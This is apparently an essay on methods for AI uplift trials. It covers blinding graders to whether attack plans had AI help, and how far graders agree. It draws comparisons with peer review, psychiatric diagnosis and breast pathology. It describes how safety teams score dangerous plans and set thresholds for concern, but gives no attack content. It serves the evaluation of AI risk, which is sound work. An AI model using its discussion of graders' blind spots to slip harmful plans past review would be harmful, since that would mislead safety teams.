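Researchers could also tell participants to hide their use of AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan their work. Judges shown one piece from each group chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. With so few writers, a few naturally chatty people in the warned group could account for the difference. Participants who disguise their text also have less time to plan.

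Rewriting every plan in one style is the most thorough remedy. It should weaken all three biases if the rewriter also keeps the plans to a similar length. But the rewriter has to interpret each plan and may fill gaps without noticing. Suppose internet-only plans leave out four of ten necessary steps and AI-assisted plans leave out two. If the rewriter supplies half of the missing steps, the measured difference in completeness will fall from two steps to one, half its true size. A rewriter who shortens the plans may delete the details that made one plan better than another.

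An AI model could rewrite the plans cheaply, but it may be even more likely than a person to correct mistakes, because it was trained on so much correct science. People would need about 1,400 hours to rewrite Amazon's roughly 700 plans at two hours each. They would also need enough expertise to preserve the technical meaning and the discipline to leave the errors in.

Rewriting may not hide a plan's origin completely either. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite human-written texts to disguise their style. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could still identify who wrote about 15% of a set of private peer reviews, down from 41% before rewriting, and rewriting made little difference for stories. In the 860-document test, Fable 5.2 could usually tell whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas behind entirely AI-written prose. Human graders are probably much worse at this, but rewriting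 would not be enough to blind an AI grader.

A research team can reduce the work by rewriting only a random sample of plans and having different graders score the original and rewritten versions. If both versions show the same uplift, style probably had little effect. If the uplift shrinks after rewriting, a specialist needs to compare the steps in the two versions to tell whether the rewriting removed a bias or real differences.

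Researchers could measure the effect of polish more directly by adding decoys. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people compared human-written scientific texts with AI-improved versions, judging clarity, trustworthiness and other qualities. In an uplift study, a model could improve the wording of 20 internet-only plans without changing their content, and these decoys could be mixed in with the other plans. If the decoys score 0.4 points higher than the originals, about that much of the measured uplift could come from polish. The decoys need the same check for added content as rewritten plans do, and each one takes grading time.

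### Asking graders to guess

The simplest test of blinding is to ask graders which arm they think produced each plan. Bang's blinding index turns their answers into a number for each arm:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means every guess was right, 0 is what random guessing would give on average, and −1 means every guess was wrong. Both arms matter, as these two invented graders show. Each is asked the origin of 50 AI-assisted and 50 internet-only plans and answers "don't know" for ten plans in each arm.

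| | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted plans: guessed "AI" / "no AI" | 30 / 10 | 30 / 10 |
| Internet-only plans: guessed "AI" / "no AI" | 10 / 30 | 30 / 10 |
| Index for AI-assisted arm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Index for internet-only arm | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The first grader can partly tell the arms apart, while the second suspects AI in both and can't tell them apart at all. By the same formula, Russell and colleagues' frequent AI users would score about 0.85 for AI-written articles and 0.93 for human-written ones. Their other readers would score 0.13 and about −0.04.

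The index for a whole panel can hide differences between its members. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, a small trial with Swiss graduate students, the outcome assessors' indices were 0.09 and −0.10, close to zero. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, which could mean the blinding was perfect or the assessor didn't want to guess. Another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23, the same pattern as the second grader's above, though the numbers were small enough that chance could explain them.

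Asking graders to guess whether a plan had AI help takes a few minutes per plan, but it is hard to choose when to ask. Graders who guess after each plan will start looking for signs of AI in the next one. If they guess only after scoring everything, they may have forgotten the early plans. Graders should also read the plans in random order. *Can Humans Tell?* found that readers who judged more than about 30 texts became less accurate and increasingly called texts fake. Few readers can have judged that many, since the average was about two each, but an Amazon grader had roughly 40 plans to score.

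A high index doesn't prove that the scores are biased, because graders can guess the arm correctly from quality alone if AI help makes plans much better. Asking graders the reason for each guess helps, because "it uses the word *crucial* in every paragraph" suggests they recognized the writing style, while "no novice would have known this step" suggests they were judging quality. Comparing the uplift found by graders who guessed well and graders who guessed badly doesn't show whether the scores are biased, since the first group may be better at judging plans.

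It would be better to first use harmless texts to measure how well each grader recognises AI writing. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 a text, so their 60-article test would cost $120 per grader at that rate, and rather more for specialists. If graders who recognise AI writing find much less uplift than equally qualified colleagues who don't, recognition is a likely cause. Researchers can then report both groups' uplift figures. They can't reliably subtract the bias, because *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that in medical research no method of analysis reliably corrects it once it has entered the data.

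### Whether fluent, complete text is part of the help

These remedies may remove some real uplift. An attacker with a good model would also get a long, clear and well-organised plan, so a trial that strips out length and clarity could underestimate the danger. On this view, OpenAI's longer answers were part of the help the model gave its users and should not be corrected for.

The objection is strongest for completeness. If a participant would not have thought of a step without the model, the extra sentence describing it is uplift, and no remedy should delete it. If the participant would have known the step anyway but not bothered to write it down, the extra sentence wouldn't change an attack by that person. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the written plans, but they could with short interviews. They could ask a random sample of participants from both arms about the steps missing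 from their plans, then have graders score the answers. The interviews would take participants' and interviewers' time, and the questions may prompt participants to think of steps they hadn't considered.

Polished writing is of limited use to an attacker. It helps if accomplices have to follow the plan, or if a tired person has to follow it months later, but it does not correct a wrong temperature. A grader's recognition that a plan had AI help is no use to an attacker at all, so researchers can try to eliminate it without losing any real uplift.

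A study can have graders score both the original documents and a bare list of each plan's steps. The first set of scores estimates the value of everything the model produced, including its clarity, and the second estimates how much better the technical content was. Readers can choose between the two results according to whether they think clarity matters. Extracting the steps could change a plan's content, as rewriting could, so a second person would have to check a sample against the originals.

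## Agreement among reviewers of papers and grant proposals

Researchers have studied disagreement among peer reviewers since the 1960s, so there is far more evidence about it than about disagreement among graders of attack plans. Grant reviewers do a similar job to these graders, since both score a written account of work that nobody has done yet. Paper reviewers judge finished work, but they too score a long technical document without an answer key.

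### How closely reviewers agree

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.34 for a single reviewer, and the average kappa was 0.17. These averages may be too high, because larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published when their reviewers agreed. Giving large studies more weight lowered the average ICC to 0.23. If an uplift study reported an ICC of 0.80 from 20 plans, that figure could be too high for the same reason.

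Reviewers of grant proposals agree about as poorly as reviewers of papers. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found an ICC of 0.26 for a single reviewer. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging three to five reviews per application raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers for each application.

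A European Union programme seems to have done much better. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement on 24,897 proposals, with a median deviation between reviewers of 5.4 points out of 100. But small gaps between scores don't guarantee a high ICC. The Norwegian funder whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest ICC, because its applications were so similar in quality that small gaps could change their ranking. The European proposals were also generally strong, so their ICC may be low too.

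Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from reviewers' differing opinions of particular applications, as with Chloe and the no-knead loaf. If plan graders are similar, adjusting for severity will protect a trial from uneven assignment of graders but won't make the scores much more reliable.

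These studies support the earlier suggestion that research teams should assume an ICC of about 0.3 for a single grader.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees to measure how reviewer disagreement affects decisions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers from 2021. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers per committee, and neither committee knew that another was judging the same paper.

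| | Second committee accepts | Second committee refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee refuses | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first accepted (52%), and the first rejected 96 of the 195 that the second accepted (49%). The overall disagreement rate is lower because it includes the 580 papers that both committees rejected, which have no bearing on how well they agreed about acceptances. Kappa, which corrects for much of this, is 0.34.

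The 2014 experiment had similar results with fewer papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%) and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That share is uncertain because so few papers were accepted, and the paper's analysis puts it between 38% and 62%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also examined what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

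| Share of papers accepted | Papers on which the committees disagree | Acceptances that the other committee refuses | Refusals expected from random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The last row counts only papers that a committee picked for a talk or special mention. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common. As acceptance became rarer, the committees disagreed about fewer papers, but their choices came closer to random. The same could happen with attack plans if few of them are viable.

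A comparison between arms can still be informative despite some disagreement among graders. The two NeurIPS committees accepted almost the same number of papers, 206 and 195, although they often chose different ones. Two panels might therefore count similar numbers of viable plans in each arm of a trial, though their errors would still blur the difference between the arms. A finding that rests on one plan is much less secure, and Anthropic's rule for Claude Mythos Preview, under which a single strong plan could have been notable, allowed for such a finding. A panel could rate that plan too high or too low, since a paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other.

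Unanimity within a panel is not proof either. For 24 of the 882 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

The organisers asked the senior reviewers why they had disagreed and received 99 replies. In 48% the respondent called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in just 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. Authors may have added to the disagreement, because some replied in detail only to the committee that gave them higher scores.

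Reviewers at the same conference could also flag papers for ethical concerns, a task that resembles picking out dangerous plans. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 96% of all 882 papers, with a kappa of 0.11.

### Weak work and strong work

Reviewers agree more about what to reject than about what to accept or fund. Cicchetti's 1991 research review reported this pattern for grant proposals. The NeurIPS table shows it too, with 85% agreement on rejection and 49% on acceptance, using the formula given earlier for each verdict. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often.

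Part of this pattern comes from where the cutoff lies. In that study, scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and only applications scoring under 2.0 counted as fundable. Reviewers could give a weak application a 3 and a 5 and still agree not to fund it. Their scores also differed more for weaker applications.

Reviewers can also fail to agree because the work they are judging varies little in quality. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 strong applications, all of which eventually won funding. They found no agreement among the reviewers on the quality of the applications, or on how many strengths and weaknesses should earn a given score.

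*Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, analyzes 72 proposals to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, each scored by three reviewers. The estimated ICC for a single reviewer was 0.37 across the full set, but it often fell to exactly zero when only the top proposals were kept. The result from Pier and colleagues therefore shows that reviewers could not rank strong applications, but it leaves open whether they could separate strong from weak.

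Later citations give a rough check on reviewers' judgement. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among papers accepted in 2014 (0.05) and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations measure quality imperfectly, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. If plan graders have the same weakness, they will reliably discard hopeless plans but struggle to rank the best few, which a safety team most needs to understand.

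The reviewers' confidence in their judgement had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, and it predicted citations better than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both made reviewers confident and attracted readers. A grader's confidence in a score may likewise depend on how well a participant writes.

Asking graders for a range would show whether two of them firmly disagree or are both unsure. Reviewers seem able to give one. The Unjournal arranges evaluations of research papers, and its *Unjournal data update* reports that only 10 of 851 ranges failed to include the evaluator's own central estimate.

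### Discussion and borrowed opinions

Reviewers who discuss proposals agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for mock-panel reviewers scoring alone. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within each panel but was −0.05 between panels. Someone who saw only one panel's final scores would have thought them fairly reliable. RAND's graders also discussed plans before giving their final scores, and no second panel scored the same plans.

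The NeurIPS data fit this explanation. From the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at about 0.50 after correction for reviewers' severity. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, possibly because members of a committee had influenced one another. In 2021, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers. The correlation of 0.575 implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer, close to the average in journals.

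AI-written reviews could raise agreement in the same misleading way. Suppose half the variance in a reviewer's score comes from the paper and half from the reviewer's own errors, so two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50. Each reviewer then gets a score from the same AI model and submits the average of that score and their own. If the model is as error-prone as a reviewer, the correlation rises to 0.83. But the average of three such reviews is no more accurate than before, because all three now contain the model's error. The Spearman–Brown formula would give that average a reliability of 0.94, but its actual reliability is 0.75.

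A model that judged papers much better than the reviewers would make the average score more accurate, but the agreement figure would not show whether it had. The same problem would arise if plan graders consulted a chatbot. It would be worse if the chatbot had also helped write the plans, since it might miss the same mistakes when grading as it did when writing.

### Whether plan graders should agree more

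Peer reviewers judge correctness, but also importance and originality, which are partly matters of taste. NeurIPS reviewers had to combine quality, clarity, originality and significance into a single score, and each could weigh them differently. Whether an attack plan would work is a more factual question, so it should be easier for plan graders to agree.

However, the evidence is mixed on whether reviewers agree more in factual subjects. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 13% more disagreement in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, but Bornmann and colleagues found no difference between disciplines.

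Plan graders may also see a wider range of quality than paper reviewers do. People who submit papers to a leading conference are mostly trained researchers, while an uplift trial can include both novices and specialists. A wider range should raise the ICC, unless nearly every plan fails, as in Reflection AI's trial.

Training on a detailed rubric is a weaker reason to expect better agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that found only ten controlled trials of training for peer reviewers and no clear evidence of a method that works. The training in those trials may have been less specific than practice scoring sample plans with a rubric, but the psychiatrists described earlier had similar practice and still agreed poorly.

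Having the same few people read many items looks more promising. Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian scheme in which a small number of highly qualified readers each reviewed every proposal in their subfield. Each proposal had 4.3 readers on average, and their combined ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. An applicant's record is probably easier to judge than a plan, so these figures may not apply to plans. But Amazon's graders scored roughly 40 plans each and may have benefited in a similar way.

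Plan graders are also at a disadvantage because they never find out whether a plan would have worked, whereas reviewers can later learn whether some funded projects succeeded. Expertise may not reduce disagreement either. In the Norwegian data, reviewers whom funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received harder applications. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement than ordinary ones, so giving graders more time may help a little.

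### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers consider disagreement among reviewers a strength. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who called too much agreement "a sign that the review process is *not* working well", because it suggests that the reviewers are too alike and some are redundant. They also quote Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement may show that a panel represents many views of what good research is. An editor who asks a statistician and a biologist to review the same paper wants them to notice different things.

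Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. A conference whose reviewers all shared a prejudice against one kind of paper would reject that kind every time. Shared prejudice would be worse in an uplift study, because a panel that always dismissed one route to an attack would never find that AI helped with it.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that variety has value, but they argue that if a different choice of reviewers would probably reverse a decision, the outcome depends more on who reviews the proposal than on its quality.

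On a panel that mixes technical and operational experts, the argument for variety applies only to the differences between the two groups. The table shows two invented plans, scored from 0 to 10.

| | Technical expert 1 | Technical expert 2 | Operational expert 1 | Operational expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Plan B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

The scores for Plan A are informative because they suggest good logistics and weak science. For Plan B, the two experts in each field disagree with each other, so differences in expertise can't explain the disagreement. An agreement statistic for all four graders wouldn't distinguish between the two plans. Researchers should therefore calculate the ICC separately for each group of experts. Amazon could have done this, because it had two graders of each kind for every plan.

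The average of 4.5 also omits what the two kinds of expert found in Plan A. When one reviewer tells an editor that a proof is wrong and another says the paper is well written, the editor does not average the two opinions.

In 2021, when two committees reviewed the same paper, NeurIPS accepted it if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. The organisers rejected four papers because of such flaws. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers accepted the papers on conditions that both committees helped to set.

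A safety team could count a plan as viable if either group of experts thought it would work, unless the other group could name a step that would fail. This would catch more of the dangerous plans than Amazon's rule of taking the lower figure, and a chemist with a specific objection could still overrule a security expert who found the plan convincing. Graders would have to give written reasons, and someone would have to decide whether an attacker could fix the faulty step.

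## Agreement among clinicians making a diagnosis

Psychiatrists tried to reduce disagreement among themselves, whereas journals and funding bodies have mostly accepted it among their reviewers. Half a century of studies shows how much the psychiatrists succeeded. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, are also a useful comparison because they sort cases on a scale from harmless to dangerous, as graders do with attack plans.

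### The same patients in two countries

American psychiatrists used to diagnose schizophrenia much more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed depression or mania. In 1971, Kendell and colleagues tested whether the patients or the psychiatrists differed. They showed the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. The American and British audiences strongly disagreed about some of the patients. The American idea of schizophrenia included much of what British psychiatrists called depression, mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

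Cooper and colleagues, who worked on the same project, compared patients entering an American state hospital with patients entering an English mental hospital. The two groups' diagnoses differed less when the project's staff made them than they did in the hospitals' records, but some real difference between the patients remained.

If two companies' trials find different amounts of uplift, the difference could likewise come from the models or from the panels. The psychiatrists' solution would work there too. One panel could score a sample of plans from both trials without knowing which company's trial each plan came from.

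### What written criteria achieved

Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) re-examined the early studies in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* and concluded that reliability was "not good". The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which gave explicit criteria for each disorder. The next table shows kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, before and after that change. The first two columns come from *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from trials of the fifth edition, DSM-5.

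| Diagnosis | Early studies | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Depression and mania | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.28 for major depression, 0.56 for bipolar I |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalised anxiety |

Agreement among clinicians rose sharply and then fell back to roughly where it had started. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had two clinicians interview each patient separately. The clinicians, who worked at 11 academic centres and did not know of any earlier diagnosis, interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of the criteria. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients to measure agreement, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40.

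The result for major depression was the most troubling because the disorder is so common. At one site in Houston, clinicians diagnosed it in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. Those figures imply that when one clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, there was only a 52% chance that a second clinician would too. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, the chance was about 82%.

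Regier and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement on major depression to patients who have several disorders at once. The wording of the criteria can't explain the fall, because the criteria had not changed since the previous edition. If one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol misuse and post-traumatic stress, while another thinks post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms, they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three. Plan graders can differ in the same way when one records only a mistake and another also records its consequences.

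Clinicians using the same criteria also agreed much more at some sites than at others. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. For mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. A company that adopts another company's rubric should therefore measure how well its own graders agree.

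According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the writers of DSM-III and the two editions after it used field trial results extensively to revise the diagnostic criteria before publication. Uplift researchers could revise their grading criteria in the same way, using a batch of pilot plans.

### One interview or two

Part of the fall in agreement after DSM-III probably came from stricter testing. About a third of the patients in the DSM-III trials had only one interview, which two clinicians rated. In the DSM-IV trials, pairs of highly trained clinicians often watched the same videotape of a carefully selected patient. According to an article in Psychiatric News, such methods inflate reliability because a patient may come across differently on different days. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, similarly told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of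 depression and anxiety can change over several weeks.

Suppose lasting differences between patients cause 50% of the variation in a symptom score, day-to-day changes cause 20% and clinicians' judgement causes 30%. Two clinicians who score the same recording of each patient will have a reliability of 0.70. If they see the patients on different days, their reliability will be 0.50, even though their judgement is just as good.

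Graders who all read the same attack plan are like clinicians who all make a diagnosis from the same recording. The graders' agreement doesn't show whether the participant would have written an equally good plan on another day. This matters little for a comparison between large study arms, because good and bad days will mostly balance out, but it matters for a finding that rests on a single plan.

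Anthropic's red-teamers each rate their own session with a model, so they are more like clinicians who hold separate interviews. If they rated shared transcripts, their agreement would reflect their judgement but not how skilfully each of them questions the model. A company could measure both by having two experts work through the same scenario separately, then rate their own and each other's sessions.

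Doctors can still disagree when they see the same evidence. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two of nine written cases each, choosing from 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

In the typical cases, 94% of the doctors recognised bipolar disorder and 88% recognised depression. But only 37% diagnosed schizophrenia in a case that the researchers had written to fit it, while 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors focused on a striking symptom, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. The classification the doctors were using ranks some disorders above others for this situation, but many did not apply the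 ranking.

A rubric in which one fatal error overrides everything else carries the same risk, because a grader impressed by a plan's logistics may forget to apply the rule. Asking graders about fatal errors first would probably help.

The survey is a limited test of written criteria because the researchers didn't tell the doctors to go through them. The researchers also included three schizophrenia cases, partly because they expected them to be hard, and including these cases lowered the overall figure. But skipping the criteria may be normal. Zimmerman (2015), in *Does the Adequacy of Clinicians' Diagnostic Practice in Routine Clinical Settings Matter?*, discusses findings that clinicians don't check thoroughly enough whether a patient meets all of them. Similarly, many CVSS users had never read the official guide.

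### A standard that moved

The labels for kappa values also changed. According to Boberg and colleagues, Spitzer and Fleiss in 1974 considered only kappas above 0.70 satisfactory, so the early figure of 0.57 for schizophrenia was not. Regier and colleagues called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", which included the later schizophrenia figure of 0.46. Only one of the 23 DSM-5 diagnoses, major neurocognitive disorder at 0.78, would have met the 1974 standard.

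The trial's designers had argued that the older standards were unrealistically high. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, objected that psychiatric researchers had traditionally called any kappa below 0.40 poor. The designers published their argument before the results, so they were not simply excusing a bad outcome. Regier and colleagues add that many medical diagnoses are no more reliable under ordinary clinical conditions. Even so, a reader who compared the word "good" across the decades would think that agreement on schizophrenia had improved. An uplift study can avoid this confusion by stating the lowest acceptable reliability in advance and publishing the number along with the label.

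### Breast biopsies and the middle of the scale

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues had 115 American pathologists each read slides from 60 biopsies. The researchers compared the 6,900 readings with the diagnoses of three leading specialists, who had read every slide independently and then discussed their differences.

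The pathologists sorted the biopsies into four categories. Benign tissue is harmless. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth that may become invasive, and invasive cancer has already spread into the surrounding tissue.

| Specialists' diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
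| Benign | 87% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Atypia | 35% | 48% | 17% | Under 1% |
| DCIS | 6% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | Under 1% | 0% | 3% | 96% |

Agreement was high at both ends of the scale and poor for atypia. Pathologists can err in either direction on a middle category, which lowers agreement, but this only partly explains the result because DCIS is also a middle category and reached 84%. Elmore and colleagues note that tissue changes gradually from benign to malignant and that pathologists impose the boundaries. The specialists also had trouble with atypia. Their own first readings matched their final diagnosis for 80% of those biopsies, compared with 97% for DCIS.

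A plan near a threshold of concern is like a biopsy with atypia, and it needs more readers than a hopeless plan does. If every biopsy with atypia drew readings in the proportions shown above, the median of three independent readings would be atypia 64% of the time, and the median of eleven 85% of the time. Eleven readers would do slightly worse on atypia than a single reader did on benign tissue.

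In practice extra readers would help less than this, because some biopsies mislead most readers. For 17 biopsies on which the specialists had initially disagreed, the most common reading among 27 to 30 participants differed from the specialists' final diagnosis.

Amazon's rule, which added a grader when two scores were at least 3 points apart, can miss disagreements about whether a plan reaches the threshold for concern. If a study sets that threshold at 8 out of 10, scores of 7 and 8 fall on opposite sides of it but would not trigger another grading. A better rule would add graders whenever the independent scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold or their average is close to it. Two graders would be enough for plans that both consider hopeless.

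Asking for help only when a grader feels unsure isn't enough. The pathologists told Elmore and colleagues that they would have wanted a second opinion on 36% of readings. Those readings matched the specialists 63% of the time, against 82% for the others, so the pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. But 47% of all the mismatches, calculated from the published figures, came from readings for which the pathologist wanted no second opinion.

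Doctors can also respond to the middle category, atypia, with more frequent scans or preventive drugs, and Elmore and colleagues suggest getting a formal second opinion first. A company that must either add every safeguard or add none makes a much larger error when it misclassifies a borderline plan. A comparable middle option would be to monitor more closely while more experts read the plan.

### Second readings

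Much of the disagreement about atypia appears even when one person reads the same tissue twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* describes a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies again after six months. They repeated their original diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. These rates are close to their rates of agreement with the specialists, so disagreement about atypia may come more from each pathologist drawing the boundary inconsistently than from fixed differences of opinion between pathologists. If so, averaging several readings should help more than it would with the psychiatrists who held different views of good care.

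Reading every case twice finds few problems. The same paper describes a review of 4,950 biopsies before surgery in which the second diagnosis differed from the original in 403 cases, about one in twelve. Reviewing every case may be worthwhile before an operation, but a study with a limited budget would gain more by concentrating second readings on borderline cases.

Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, compared the original reports on 610 breast specimens with a specialist's later review. According to *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies*, the kappas in that series were 0.62 for atypical lobular hyperplasia and 0.66 for lobular carcinoma in situ, two closely related conditions. The second paper describes an older study in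 which pathologists correctly identified only 17% of atypical lobular hyperplasia cases and 58% of lobular carcinoma in situ cases. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers counted the two as one category.

Merging two categories is harmless if both lead to the same response. Elmore and colleagues merged two categories of benign tissue because doctors usually treat them alike. A company that would take the same action for a feasibility score of 0 or 1 can ignore disagreement between those scores. If it would add safeguards at 2 but not at 1, merging 1 and 2 would raise the agreement figure by hiding the disagreement that affects its decision.

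### Agreement on the wrong categories

Critics of explicit criteria object that doctors can agree on a label even if it does not correspond to a real disease. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) describes most or all psychiatric diagnoses as open concepts, with fuzzy boundaries, a list of signs that researchers can always extend, and an inner nature that nobody yet understands. On this view, the DSM-5 criteria for schizophrenia are an imperfect guide to the disorder, and doctors who treat them as the disorder itself may stop looking for better criteria. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can reliably identify even though patients with a fever do not all have the same disease.

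Defenders reply that agreement has to come first. If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, a study of it will include a mixture of patients, and researchers can't expect them to share a cause or respond to the same drug. Spitzer and Fleiss had already written in 1974 that a reliable system may not be valid but an unreliable one must be invalid.

That last claim is better understood as a limit, because a score's correlation with the truth can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The limit is about 0.53 for a reliability of 0.28 and 0.90 for a reliability of 0.81.

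Both sides agree that reliability is only a first step, but they dispute whether psychiatrists went on to test whether their categories were justified. Regier and colleagues say that reliability was never the ultimate goal, and they list tests that would justify a category, including whether its patients have a similar course of illness, respond to similar treatment, have relatives with the same disorder and share laboratory findings. This defence is sound as long as such tests are possible. Most of them aren't possible for an attack plan, so researchers who improve a rubric until their graders agree have completed only the first step.

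### Outcomes, practice and feedback

Clinicians seem to have every advantage over plan graders, but some of these advantages are smaller than they look.

Doctors can check a diagnosis against what later happens to the patient, but this reveals errors most clearly at the ends of the diagnostic scale, where doctors already agree. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 specialists in Britain and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies that had divided local groups of pathologists. The researchers chose biopsies for which later surgery had found nothing malignant and the next mammogram was normal. These outcomes don't settle whether the cells were atypical, because atypia only raises the risk of cancer and surgery may have removed the abnormal tissue. Elmore and colleagues likewise had no evidence that their three specialists predicted patients' outcomes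 better than the other pathologists did.

Clinicians also see far more cases. Nearly three-quarters of the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study read at least five breast biopsies a week, so within two months they would read more cases than the roughly 40 plans each Amazon grader scored. Practice seems to help a little. Pathologists who read fewer than five a week matched the specialists 72% of the time, and those who read at least 20 matched them 80% of the time. Among the doctors Boberg and colleagues surveyed, however, agreement didn't differ significantly between those with less than five years' experience and those with 15 or more. Plan graders' lack of practice may therefore reduce their agreement less than one would expect, though it could still make their scores less accurate.

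Besides judging a more factual question than the psychiatrists did, plan graders all read the same document and can take hours over it. Sharing a document and having more time might make them agree more than the psychiatrists did, but would help less with plans near a threshold, where the difficulty is conflicting evidence.

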